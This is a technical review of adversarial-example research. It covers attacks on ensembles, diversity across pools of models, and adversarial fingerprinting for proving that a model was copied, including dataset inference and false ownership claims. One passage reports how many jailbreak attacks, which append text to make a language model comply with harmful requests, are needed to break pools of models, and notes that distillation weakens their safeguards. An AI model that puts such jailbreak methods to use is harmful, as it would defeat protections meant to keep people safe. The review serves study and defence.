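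Attacks on an ensemble can miss perturbations that would succeed. One reason is that converting scores to probabilities can leave almost no gradient to follow. Another is that diverse members can have gradients that point in different directions and partly cancel, so following the average works poorly. The MORA attack gives more weight at each step to the members that are easiest to exploit. It reduced the accuracy of most of the ensembles that Yu and colleagues tested to 0% or nearly 0%, within a perturbation budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

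An attack can defeat an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities without fooling a majority of them. Suppose two of three members give the correct class a probability of 0.5 and some wrong class 0.4, while the third gives the correct class 0.01 and the wrong one 0.98. The averages are 0.34 for the correct class and 0.59 for the wrong one, so the ensemble fails even though two members are right. Yu and colleagues observed such failures in ensembles that add up their members' raw scores.

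Choosing one member at random for each input doesn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested this with ADP, DVERGE and TRS and found that none of the individual members was robust. ARC, a stronger attack, beat a standard one on all three, by large margins for DVERGE and TRS. The AutoAttack results for iGAT and CEAT may also overstate their robustness, though adversarially trained members should be more robust individually.

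### Whether the members remove shared patterns or divide them up

Separately trained DVERGE ensembles still share many weaknesses, even when the members within each share few. When Yang and colleagues built adversarial examples on separately trained DVERGE ensembles instead of ordinary ones, the accuracy of a three-member DVERGE target fell from 51.0% to 23.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.03. With eight members, it fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. These results suggest that DVERGE's members still use fragile patterns that other networks learn.

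An ensemble can have low transfer between its members and still have almost no protection against outside attacks. With a training budget of 0.03, only 8% to 10% of adversarial examples transferred between the three members, but attacks from ordinary ensembles reduced accuracy to 4.2%. This is what one would expect if each member kept a different part of what ordinary networks use. With a training budget of 0.07, transfer between members was slightly lower, at 3% to 6%, but accuracy under attacks from ordinary ensembles was 53.2%.

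Some of DVERGE's benefit probably comes from making each member more robust on its own. When Yang and colleagues matched only the responses of a late block of layers, fewer examples transferred between members, but accuracy under outside attacks was 32.8%. Using an early block gave 50.7% because the members individually resisted attacks better.

The earlier calculation with perpendicular gradients supports this reading. By that calculation, diversity among eight members can multiply the budget an attacker needs by at most 2.8. Under a direct attack, ordinary eight-member ensembles had 2.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, and DVERGE had the same accuracy at 0.04. Perpendicular gradients alone wouldn't explain this fourfold increase, though the calculation is rough and PGD may have missed some successful attacks.

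### Diversity among separately deployed models

Giving models different weaknesses may be more useful when the models work separately, because an attacker then needs a different example for each group of models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples an attacker needs by taking the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool a chosen share of a pool of models and dividing it by the size of the pool. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so they repeatedly looked for an input that fooled many of the models not yet fooled, which gives an upper estimate.

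One study compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. The models in one pool differed only in initial weights, those in another also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture too. At a budget of 0.05, breaking the third pool took substantially more attacks than breaking either of the others. But a pool that no set of attacks can break gets the highest possible score, so sturdier individual models could also have produced this result.

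Training can also make models fail more alike. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 models from the most varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single ResNet-18. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed.

They found a similar decline in language models, using attacks that add text meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Breaking every model in a pool of eight took an average of 5.4 attacks before the models were trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 4.1 afterwards. Further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the average to 3.8. In a pool of six, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Such training can also weaken each model's own safeguards. In a separate pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while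 the measure for the whole pool fell by 15.0%.

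## Proving that a model was copied with adversarial fingerprints

A model trained on another model's answers inherits some of that model's weaknesses. A model's owner can therefore look for copies by checking whether a suspect model makes the same unusual mistakes.

### The procedure

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The owner builds inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on their own model $f$ and records its answer $y_i$ to each. The inputs are usually altered images that $f$ misclassifies. Together, the inputs and answers form the fingerprint.
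2. The owner sends the inputs to the suspect model $g$ and counts the matching answers:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

3. If the match rate reaches a chosen threshold, the owner treats the suspect as a probable copy.

The test needs only the suspect model's outputs, so the owner can run it through a public interface. It also leaves the owner's model unchanged, whereas watermarking trains a hidden response into the model and can reduce its accuracy. Cao and colleagues treat a positive result as a reason to collect other evidence and perhaps sue. They assume the owner is honest, since a dishonest one could choose inputs that make other people's models look like copies.

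*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides every fingerprinting scheme into three choices: which inputs to send, how to summarize the answers, and how to decide from the summary whether the model was copied. Most research has focused on the inputs, which have to meet two demands.

The first is robustness: a copy must still match after someone has changed it. A thief who has the weights can fine-tune or prune them (delete the least important ones). A thief who can only query the model can distil a new network from its answers. A distilled copy may share neither the original's weights nor its architecture.

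The second requirement is uniqueness. Independently trained models must stay below the threshold, even if their developers used the same public dataset and architecture as the owner.

### Why shared weakness gets in the way

If fingerprinting is described as a transfer attack, the owner's model is the surrogate and the suspect model is the target. A match means the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. Anything that makes separately trained networks make the same mistakes therefore raises the risk of a false positive, in which an independent model is mistaken for a copy.

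Cao and colleagues used ordinary FGSM examples as a fingerprint for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. Fifteen fine-tuned or pruned copies had match rates of 74% to 92%. Among independent networks trained on the same data, the highest rate was 66% for ResNet20s and 78% for VGG16s, so no threshold could separate every copy from every independent model.

Sending more inputs gives a more precise estimate of each model's match rate, but an independent model that shares 78% of the mistakes will still match on 78% of a longer list. When Cao and colleagues increased the fingerprint from 100 inputs to 10,000, the results hardly improved.

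Making a fingerprint more robust can also make it less unique. In *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) made each fingerprint input by changing random noise until a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet gave it a chosen label with near certainty. To help the fingerprint survive pruning, they added random noise of up to $\delta$ to the network's weights while making each input, so that the input had to work on many slightly different versions of the network. The table shows match rates for pruned copies and for a separate VGG-19.

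| Weight noise $\delta$ | Copy with 40% of weights pruned | Copy with 80% pruned | Independent VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 56% | 24% |
| 0.003 | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| 0.007 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be about 0.1%. An input that works on many versions of VGG-16 must rely on what those versions share, and VGG-19 evidently shares much of it.

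The inputs in this table also went through a filter that removes the lowest spatial frequencies, which correspond to broad patches of light and colour. Without the filter or any weight noise, VGG-19 matched on 47% of inputs instead of 16%, so broad patterns seem to be part of what the two networks share. These results cover only one pair of closely related architectures, which Wang and colleagues chose as a worst case.

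### IPGuard: inputs near the decision boundary

IPGuard, the method that Cao and colleagues proposed, places each input close to the decision boundary of the owner's model. Let $Z_c$ be the score that the model gives to class $c$ before it converts scores to probabilities. The search starts from an image that the model assigns to class $i$, picks another class $j$, and changes the image to minimize

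$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i - Z_j + k) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\max_{t \ne i,j} Z_t - Z_i\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \max(0, s).$$

The first term is zero once class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$. The second is zero once no class other than $j$ scores higher than $i$, which keeps the input near the boundary between $i$ and $j$. Suppose $k = 1$ and the scores are 6 for class $i$, 4 for class $j$ and 3 for the next best class, so the total is 3. If the search changes the score for $i$ to 5 and the score for $j$ to 6, the total falls to zero and the search stops.

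A larger $k$ puts the input farther from the boundary, which makes both a modified copy and an independent model more likely to give the expected answer. The best results came from starting with a training image and targeting the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

IPGuard doesn't limit how much it changes an input, so the results needn't be adversarial examples in the strict sense. This makes it much faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard built 100 inputs in 38 seconds, while Carlini–Wagner took more than five hours. The two methods were about equally good at telling copies from independent models.

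| Suspect models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or pruned copies | 71–100% | 99–100% | 90–100% |
| Independent, same data and architecture | 0–9% | 0–2% | Not tested |
| Independent, same data, other architectures | 0–3% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The second row covers 50 retrained networks for each CIFAR dataset. These low rates are compatible with the evidence that such networks share many weaknesses. Katzir and Elovici also found little transfer on MNIST when their adversarial examples barely crossed the surrogate's boundary, because retraining moves the boundary slightly.

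Distillation also moves the decision boundary, because a distilled copy has to relearn it from the original model's answers, whereas a pruned copy keeps most of the owner's weights and therefore most of the boundary's exact position. Cao and colleagues left distillation to later work. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) tested it in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* and found that distilled copies matched the original model's answers on 17.61% of IPGuard's fingerprints, compared with 16.29% for independent models.

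### Conferrable examples

Lukas and colleagues looked for inputs that distilled copies would get wrong in the same way as the owner's model, but that independent models would not. They call these conferrable examples. For an input $x$ with the expected wrong answer $t$, let $\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{M}, x; t)$ be the share of models in a set $\mathcal{M}$ that answer $t$. With a set of copies $\mathcal{S}$ and a set of independent models $\mathcal{R}$, the score is

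$$\mathrm{Confer}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{R}, x; t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x; t)\big).$$

An input that fools 90% of copies and 40% of independent models scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, while one that fools every model scores zero.

The owner has to train both sets. For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies on images labelled by the owner's model and 18 independent models on the same images with their true labels. All were ResNet20s, like the owner's model. Let $\mathrm{Surr}(x)$ and $\mathrm{Ref}(x)$ be the average class probabilities from the copies and from the independent models. The method combines them into one output,

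$$E(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Surr}(x)\,(1 - \mathrm{Ref}(x))\big),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Starting from an ordinary image $x_0$, it then looks for an altered version $x'$ within the perturbation budget that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = H\big(1, \max_t E(x')_t\big) - H\big(f(x_0), f(x')\big) + H\big(f(x'), \mathrm{Surr}(x')\big).$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when two sets of probabilities agree. The first term favours inputs for which the copies predict some class that the independent models do not. The second pushes the owner's model away from its original prediction, and the third keeps the copies in agreement with it. The owner does not need to choose a target class, as an attacker usually would, because the expected answer is whatever class the owner's model predicts at the end. The owner keeps only inputs with a score of at least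 0.95 on the 36 local models.

The scores were much lower on new models. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, the average was nearly perfect on the 36 networks used in the search but 0.49 on new ones. Much of the apparent difference between copies and independent models was therefore specific to those networks, and Lukas and colleagues suggest that a larger set would help.

| Dataset and budget | Distilled copies | Independent models |
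|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 85% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.15 | 98% | 75% |
| ImageNet32, 0.15 | 76–99% | 34–61% |

The CIFAR-10 rates are averages over new models. ImageNet32 contains small versions of ImageNet photographs, and this test used 100 of its classes. The ImageNet32 ranges cover five architectures, all of which the owner could also use when building the fingerprint. A larger budget increased the match rate more for independent models than for copies.

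Independent models matched far more often than the roughly 10% expected by chance on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues attribute this partly to the many inputs that lay between similar classes, such as cat and dog, where a model that made any mistake was likely to make the expected one. They also say that models trained on the same dataset were more likely to share weaknesses. Independent models trained on CINIC, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10, matched significantly less often than those trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A developer who trains honestly on the owner's public dataset is therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged for copying than one who uses other data. Because CINIC changes both the training examples and their distribution, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of sharing each.

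With well-chosen thresholds, the gap was still wide enough to be useful. Lukas and colleagues measured it with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher match rate than a randomly chosen independent model. Guessing gives 0.5. Conferrable examples reached 1.0 in a test on ten new models, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. But ten models are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if a method wrongly flags none of ten independent models, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

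A thief can also remove the fingerprint. When Lukas and colleagues used adversarial training to make a distilled copy, its match rate at a budget of 0.025 fell to 15%, well below the rate of more than 50% for independent models. A thief who had CIFAR-10 images could also escape detection by starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet32. Having true labels for up to half of the CIFAR-10 images was not enough to escape detection.

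### Universal perturbations

An adversarial example reveals the boundary's position near one image, and distillation can change such local details. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for something that depends on the boundary as a whole. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $v$ that changes a model's answer on most images:

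$$P_x\big[f(x + v) \ne f(x)\big] \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \|v\|_2 \le \xi.$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed share of failures and $\xi$ is the perturbation budget. The patterns in the experiments worked on more than 80% of images.

The owner computes $v$ on their own model and sorts the training images into 100 clusters according to the responses of the model's last layer. They take one image from each cluster, so that the images cover different parts of the boundary, and query the suspect with and without $v$:

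$$\big[g(x_1),\, g(x_1 + v),\, \dots,\, g(x_{100}),\, g(x_{100} + v)\big].$$

Instead of counting matching labels, Peng and colleagues train another network, an encoder, to turn this list into a vector. Their training examples are five copies of the owner's model and five independent models. The encoder learns to give copies nearly the same vector as the owner's model and to give independent models a different one. The similarity score is the cosine between the vectors of the owner's model and the suspect model.

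| Dataset | Average similarity, distilled copies | Average similarity, independent models | AUC | AUC of IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00–0.11 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.05–0.30 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.73–0.82 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The ranges cover different architectures and, for Fashion-MNIST, different training algorithms. These scores can't be compared with match rates, because Peng and colleagues trained the encoder to separate the two groups.

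For each dataset, Peng and colleagues trained the owner's model on half of the training set, and the independent models on samples of the same size that partly overlapped with that half. To test whether the shared examples mattered, they trained 20 independent models on Fashion-MNIST with overlaps from 0 to 90%. More overlap didn't make these models harder to tell from copies. In this test, training on the same examples added little to the effect of training on the same distribution.

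However, none of the independent models in the main experiments had the same architecture as the owner's model, and false positives are probably most likely when the architectures match. The encoder might also have learned general signs of distillation, such as unusual confidence levels, instead of signs of this owner's model. Testing it on copies of someone else's model would help rule that out.

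The universal perturbations of independently trained models can still be related, so Peng and colleagues overstate the case for the method when they argue that independent training makes them unrelated. For example, the direction between class averages, which Tramèr and colleagues used against several kinds of model, is a universal perturbation for each class. In Peng and colleagues' measurements on Fashion-MNIST, the universal perturbations of independent models differed from the owner's about three times as much as those of copies did, but still loosely followed the same main directions.

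### Calculating the distance from the boundary

IPGuard's owner chooses the distance from the boundary by trial and error. In March 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, derived limits on it. Their method, AnaFP, starts from a training image $x$ that the owner's model classifies with high confidence. It finds the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the model's answer, and then stretches it by a factor $\tau$:

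$$x' = x + \tau\delta, \qquad \tau > 1.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the input lies on the boundary. The stretch factor should satisfy

$$1 + \frac{2e}{c\,\|\delta\|} < \tau < \frac{m}{2L\,\|\delta\|}.$$

The lower limit makes the fingerprint robust to changes in the model. If modifying the owner's model changes each class score at $x'$ by at most $e$, the expected answer's lead shrinks by at most $2e$. Close to the boundary, the lead before modification is about $(\tau - 1)\,c\,\|\delta\|$, where $c$ is the rate at which the lead grows as the input moves away from the boundary. The copy keeps the expected answer if this lead is greater than $2e$.

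The upper limit ensures uniqueness. Suppose every independent model gives the correct class a lead of at least $m$ on the original image, and that its scores change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The perturbation can reduce the lead by at most $2L\tau\|\delta\|$, so the model still gives the correct answer if this is less than $m$. The limit is stricter than necessary. Two scores can't both change by the full amount, so the 2 could be replaced with $\sqrt{2}$, which would raise the limit by 41%.

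For example, if $\|\delta\| = 0.5$, $e = 1$, $c = 8$, $m = 6$ and $L = 3$, then $\tau$ must lie between 1.5 and 2. If the independent models are more sensitive, with $L = 5$, the upper limit falls to 1.2 and no value is suitable, so AnaFP discards the image. Otherwise, it tries 500 values of $\tau$ and keeps the one farthest from both limits, because $e$ depends on where the input ends up.

The upper limit shows how shared weakness restricts a fingerprint. By the same reasoning, the owner's model can't change its answer until the perturbation is at least as long as its own $m/(2L)$. For $\tau$ to exceed 1, every independent model must therefore have a larger ratio of lead to sensitivity at that image than the owner's model. Few images are likely to qualify if the independent models include networks retrained by the owner's method.

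Yang and colleagues ran into this problem. They estimated the quantities from six copies and six independent models, and found no valid fingerprint inputs on CIFAR-10 even after ignoring the most extreme 10% or 20% of the estimates for $m$ and $L$. Ignoring 30% gave 11 inputs. They settled on the medians, which gave 56 inputs and an AUC of 0.957. Relaxing the limits much further gave 1,158 inputs but lowered the AUC to 0.896. With medians, however, about half of the independent models can have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, and about half can be more sensitive, so the formula helps to choose good inputs but no longer guarantees that independent models won't match.

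In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to ease the conflict by placing inputs near a point where many boundaries meet. With ten classes, the owner's model might give the expected class a probability of 30% and each of the others about 8%. That 22-point lead is much larger than the lead near an ordinary boundary, where two classes might have 51% and 49%. The method groups each input with slightly altered versions that have other expected answers, and keeps the groups that best separate a set of copies from a set of independent models. Geng and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms earlier methods.

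### How the methods compare

Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP and six earlier methods on 120 copies and 120 independent models for each task. For CIFAR-10, the independent models covered ten architectures, including the owner's, and started from new random weights. None had been used to build the fingerprint. The table shows AUCs for CIFAR-10.

| Kind of copy | AnaFP | Universal perturbations | IPGuard |
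|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.868 | 0.741 |
| Adversarially trained from the owner's weights | 0.983 | 0.783 | 0.616 |
| Distilled | 0.756 | 0.679 | 0.559 |
| Pruned, then distilled | 0.689 | 0.625 | 0.596 |
| Whole test set | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.715 |

AnaFP also had the highest overall AUC on CIFAR-100 (0.893), MNIST (0.963) and a set of protein structures (0.926). But these averages depend heavily on the mix of copies in the test set, where five of the six kinds start from the owner's weights and only one is distilled. IPGuard's results also depend on the kind of copy. It separated fine-tuned and pruned copies perfectly in Cao and colleagues' tests, but its AUC for distilled copies of CIFAR-10 models was between 0.56 and 0.75 in the three later studies.

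Distilled copies remain the hardest to identify. On CIFAR-100, AnaFP's AUC for them was 0.596, and no other method exceeded 0.60. On CIFAR-10, at one threshold, AnaFP caught 80% of distilled copies but also flagged 22% of independent models. The comparison leaves out conferrable examples, the method Lukas and colleagues designed for distilled copies.

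## When an independent model is mistaken for a copy

A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but an owner needs to know how often independent models match in order to choose one. That rate depends on what those models share with the owner's model.

### A threshold based on the wrong match rate

Suppose an owner has 100 fingerprint inputs for a classifier with ten classes. The owner assumes that an independent model gives the expected answer 10% of the time, as random guessing would, and treats any model with at least 20 matches as a copy. If each answer is a separate draw with probability $p$ of a match, the false positive rate is

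$$P(X \ge 20) = \sum_{k=20}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k}.$$

| Actual match rate of independent models | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 11% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 28% | 97% |

If independent models trained on the same data really match 20% of the time, the test wrongly flags more than half of them as copies. An owner who checked 1,000 such models would get about 540 false positives instead of the expected 2. With 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 200 matches, the false positive rate would still be about 51%. The owner could bring it back to the expected 0.2% by requiring 33 matches out of 100, but the test would then miss more copies.

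Match rates this high do occur, such as the 42% for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt that method in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, and the highest rate among their independent CIFAR-10 models was 28%.

The formula also underestimates the false positive rate, because it treats the 100 answers as unrelated. A model that shares one of the owner's weaknesses is more likely to share others. Suppose half of all independent models match 5% of the time and the other half 15%. The average is still 10%, but the false positive rate is about 5% instead of 0.2%, and nearly all of the wrongly accused models are ones that match 15% of the time.

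Published false positive rates have a similar weakness. For each owner's model, *Queries, Representation & Detection* calculates the share of unrelated models that a test flags, then averages these shares over owners. The resulting rate depends on which unrelated models the researchers chose. A low rate among models for other tasks is weak evidence that the test won't flag a competitor's model trained on the same public dataset as the owner's.

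### Testing for the training data instead

An owner with private training data can look for signs of that data in a suspect model instead of shared mistakes. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed checking whether the model treats the owner's training examples differently from unseen ones. Training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training examples, so a model that learned from them, directly or by copying the owner's model, should keep them farther from its boundary than unseen ones.

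Their theory uses a linear model whose inputs have a useful part, fixed by the class, and $D$ coordinates of random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After training on $m$ examples, the weights on the noise are $w = \sum_i y_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the noise in example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The model's score for the correct class of training example $j$ then includes

$$y_j\, w \cdot z_j = \|z_j\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} y_i y_j\, z_i \cdot z_j.$$

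The first term averages $D\sigma^2$ and the sum averages zero. For an unseen example only the sum remains, so training examples score higher by $D\sigma^2$ on average. If a model was trained on a separate sample, the owner's training examples are also unseen, so the expected gap is zero. In theory, the method therefore detects shared training examples but not a shared distribution.

For neural networks, the owner estimates distances using only the labels that a model returns:

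1. Starting from an example, take steps in a random direction until the label changes, and record the distance. Repeat this to get 30 distances per example.
2. Using the owner's model, train a small network to tell from these distances whether an example was private or public.
3. Measure the same distances on the suspect model, for equal numbers of private and public examples.
4. Compare the small network's average scores for the two groups with a statistical test.

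The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the suspect model treated both groups alike. With ten private examples, the p-value was about $10^{-5}$ for a distilled copy of a CIFAR-10 model and 0.675 for an independent control model. Most of the other kinds of copy also had p-values below 0.05.

Dataset inference counts any model trained on the owner's examples as stolen, even if its developer never had access to the owner's model. It therefore makes sense only when the data are private.

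### False positives from similar data

The control model in that experiment was unusually easy to clear of copying. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model was trained on the same public set that supplied the "unseen" examples. Because it had learned from the public examples and not the private ones, its gap should shift in the opposite direction from a copy's.

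Szyller and colleagues therefore split the CIFAR-10 training set at random into halves of 25,000 images. They trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other, and kept the test set as the public examples. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table shows averages over five runs with ten private examples.

| Model | Gap, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
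|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ | 1.80 | $10^{-30}$ |
| Independent, other half of the data | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.32 | $10^{-2}$ |
| Original control | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the test wrongly identified a model as a copy even though it shared no training images with the owner's model. Using up to 100 private examples increased the confidence of this false positive. The CIFAR-100 result was weaker, and a strict enough threshold would have prevented the error.

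Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Holmes*, found the same problem in fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned a VGG16 and a ResNet18, both pretrained on ImageNet, on different halves of CIFAR-10. Dataset inference flagged each network as a copy of the other, with p-values of $10^{-28}$ and $10^{-48}$. When they added noise to the VGG16 network's fine-tuning images, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 63.5%, but the p-value was still $10^{-21}$.

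In another test, the owner's model was a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned on 200 ImageNet classes, and the independent model was a different CLIP encoder fine-tuned on 200 other classes. The independent model's gap was 0.54, the same as a direct copy's.

Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on the same distribution have decision boundaries at similar distances from any given example. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such models learn shared features, which the test wrongly counts as signs of the owner's data.

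For linear models, Szyller and colleagues calculated a false positive rate of

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{kD}{8m}}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of private examples that the owner uses and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. With 50,000 training examples and ten noise coordinates, the rate is 49% for $k = 10$ and still 31% for $k = 10{,}000$. More noise coordinates would help, but they also showed that these make the linear model inaccurate when the useful signal is weak.

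This formula assumes that the owner alleges copying whenever the measured gap exceeds half its expected size, however noisy the measurement. Most of those results would be inconclusive under the statistical test that Maini and colleagues used. Szyller and colleagues also prove a result for neural networks, but it only limits the difference between two models' average margins. That doesn't imply that an independent model will behave differently on private and public examples.

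The experiments are more convincing than the proofs, but one result is hard to explain. The independent CIFAR-10 model had seen neither the owner's half nor the test set, so if both came from one distribution, it should have treated them alike on average, and extra examples shouldn't have strengthened the evidence of copying. Perhaps the training and test images differed slightly in content or processing. The small network may also have memorized distances for particular images, and these distances tend to be similar in retrained networks. Szyller and colleagues tried adding images from the other half to the public examples, and separately tried a larger network, but the p-values stayed at $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-7}$.

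Whatever the cause, honest developers could easily end up in this position. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy synthetic data from a vendor who generates a separate set for each client from the same distribution. A thief can also evade the test through adversarial training. When Szyller and colleagues trained a model this way on the owner's CIFAR-10 images, its p-value was 0.15, too high to flag it as stolen, though its accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

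### Ownership claims designed to succeed

Liu and colleagues studied dishonest ownership claims. A dishonest claimant can register adversarial examples that transfer widely, so that independent models match too. Because the examples don't depend on a particular victim, the claimant can register them before the accused model exists, so an official timestamp doesn't protect against the false claim.

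Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 methods for proving ownership, 11 based on watermarks and 5 on fingerprints, and argued that all are vulnerable in principle. They tested six, including conferrable examples and dataset inference. The table shows how often independent models gave the claimed wrong answer on 100 inputs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Some methods let the claimant use any wrong label that results, while others fix the label in advance.

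| Independent model | What it shared with the claimant's model | Any wrong label | Label fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distribution | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distribution and architecture | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training examples | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Distribution | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Distribution and architecture | 93.7% | 97.0% |
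| ImageNet, ten classes | Training examples | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Task; training data unknown | 68.4% | 68.0% |

Match rates rose by 1 to 12 percentage points when the models shared training examples as well as the distribution, but most of the weakness was present without shared examples. These targeted rates are far higher than most in earlier transfer tests. A claimant has a much easier task than most attackers because there are only ten classes, the budget is large and the claimant can choose the inputs freely.

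Liu and colleagues didn't know the architecture or training data of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognizes features of faces. But the task had only two possible answers, so any mistake by the service was also the mistake the claimant wanted. That makes a match rate of 68% less striking than it would be with ten classes.

Whether a false claim succeeds depends on the threshold. Liu and colleagues set one threshold halfway between the highest match rate among independent models and the lowest among copies. False claims exceeded it for all six methods on all three tasks. At the strictest threshold, which was the lowest match rate among copies, false claims failed against one watermarking method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against another in one CIFAR-10 setting. On CIFAR-10, a claimant whose model had only 75.0% accuracy could still exceed the halfway threshold against an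 accused model with 86.3% accuracy.

Some fingerprinting methods compare a model's whole output with the owner's instead of counting shared mistakes. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, showed that a claimant can mislead these methods with inputs that are unusually easy to classify, since accurate models all give nearly the same confident answer. In three of six cases, covering three methods on two datasets, independent models were closer to the claimant's model than real copies were on average. In the other three, the independent models moved closer but stayed farther away than the average copy.

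### Having a judge check or create the inputs

A judge could test a claim by training several independent models and trying the registered inputs on them. If the test identifies all of those models as copies too, the judge rejects the claim. Liu and colleagues consider this more practical than asking for a cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the rules. For a fingerprint, such a proof would have to cover the training of the claimant's model, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

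The check works only if the claimant had to register the inputs before the accused model appeared. Without a timestamp, a claimant can build inputs that fool the accused model but not the judge's models. The judge's models must also resemble the ones that honest developers would train. Because a claimant could learn about the judge's models through repeated disputes, Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

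The judge could create the fingerprint instead of the claimant. The claimant would register only a model, and the judge would build inputs from it if a dispute arose. This prevents the claimant from choosing inputs that transfer to independent models, but requires a judge whom owners trust with their models. It doesn't work for dataset inference, because a claimant can manipulate the training data before registering anything. It also doesn't prevent accidental matches, since inputs made in good faith can still transfer.

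Liu and colleagues argue for these two remedies but report no measurements of them. They did test adversarial training of the accused model, which lowered its match rate on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 32.5%. The burden falls on the innocent party, whose model lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy and would take 3 to 30 times as long to train. Even the reduced match rate is slightly above the 29% halfway threshold for one of the watermarking methods.

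### Fingerprints that spell out a chosen pattern

FIT-Print makes accidental and dishonest matches harder by requiring the model's responses to form a pattern that the owner registered in advance. In the main experiments, the pattern was a logo of 256 black or white squares. The owner adjusts a set of images until the model's responses to them reproduce the logo.

In one version, each bit comes from a pair of images, an original and an altered copy. The bit is $+1$ if the model's outputs for the two images have a cosine similarity of at least 0.924, and $-1$ otherwise. Another version hides parts of an image and measures how each part affects the model's uncertainty.

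Shao and colleagues set the threshold by supposing that an unrelated model produces each bit like a fair coin toss. The probability of at most 80 wrong bits out of 256 is then

$$\sum_{d=0}^{80} \binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} \approx 10^{-9}.$$

FIT-Print counts a model as a copy if 80 or fewer bits, about 31%, are wrong. Both versions of FIT-Print identified all 48 copies and flagged none of the independent models in 144 comparisons. In the same comparisons, two earlier methods, IPGuard and SAC, flagged 30.6% and 39.6%. Shao and colleagues also tried to create a false fingerprint that would transfer by building it on independent models, but the error rates on other models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

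The 144 comparisons involve only four original models (two architectures, each trained on two datasets) and modified copies of them. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the two models came from different datasets. None involved the hardest case, a model retrained from scratch with the owner's architecture and data.

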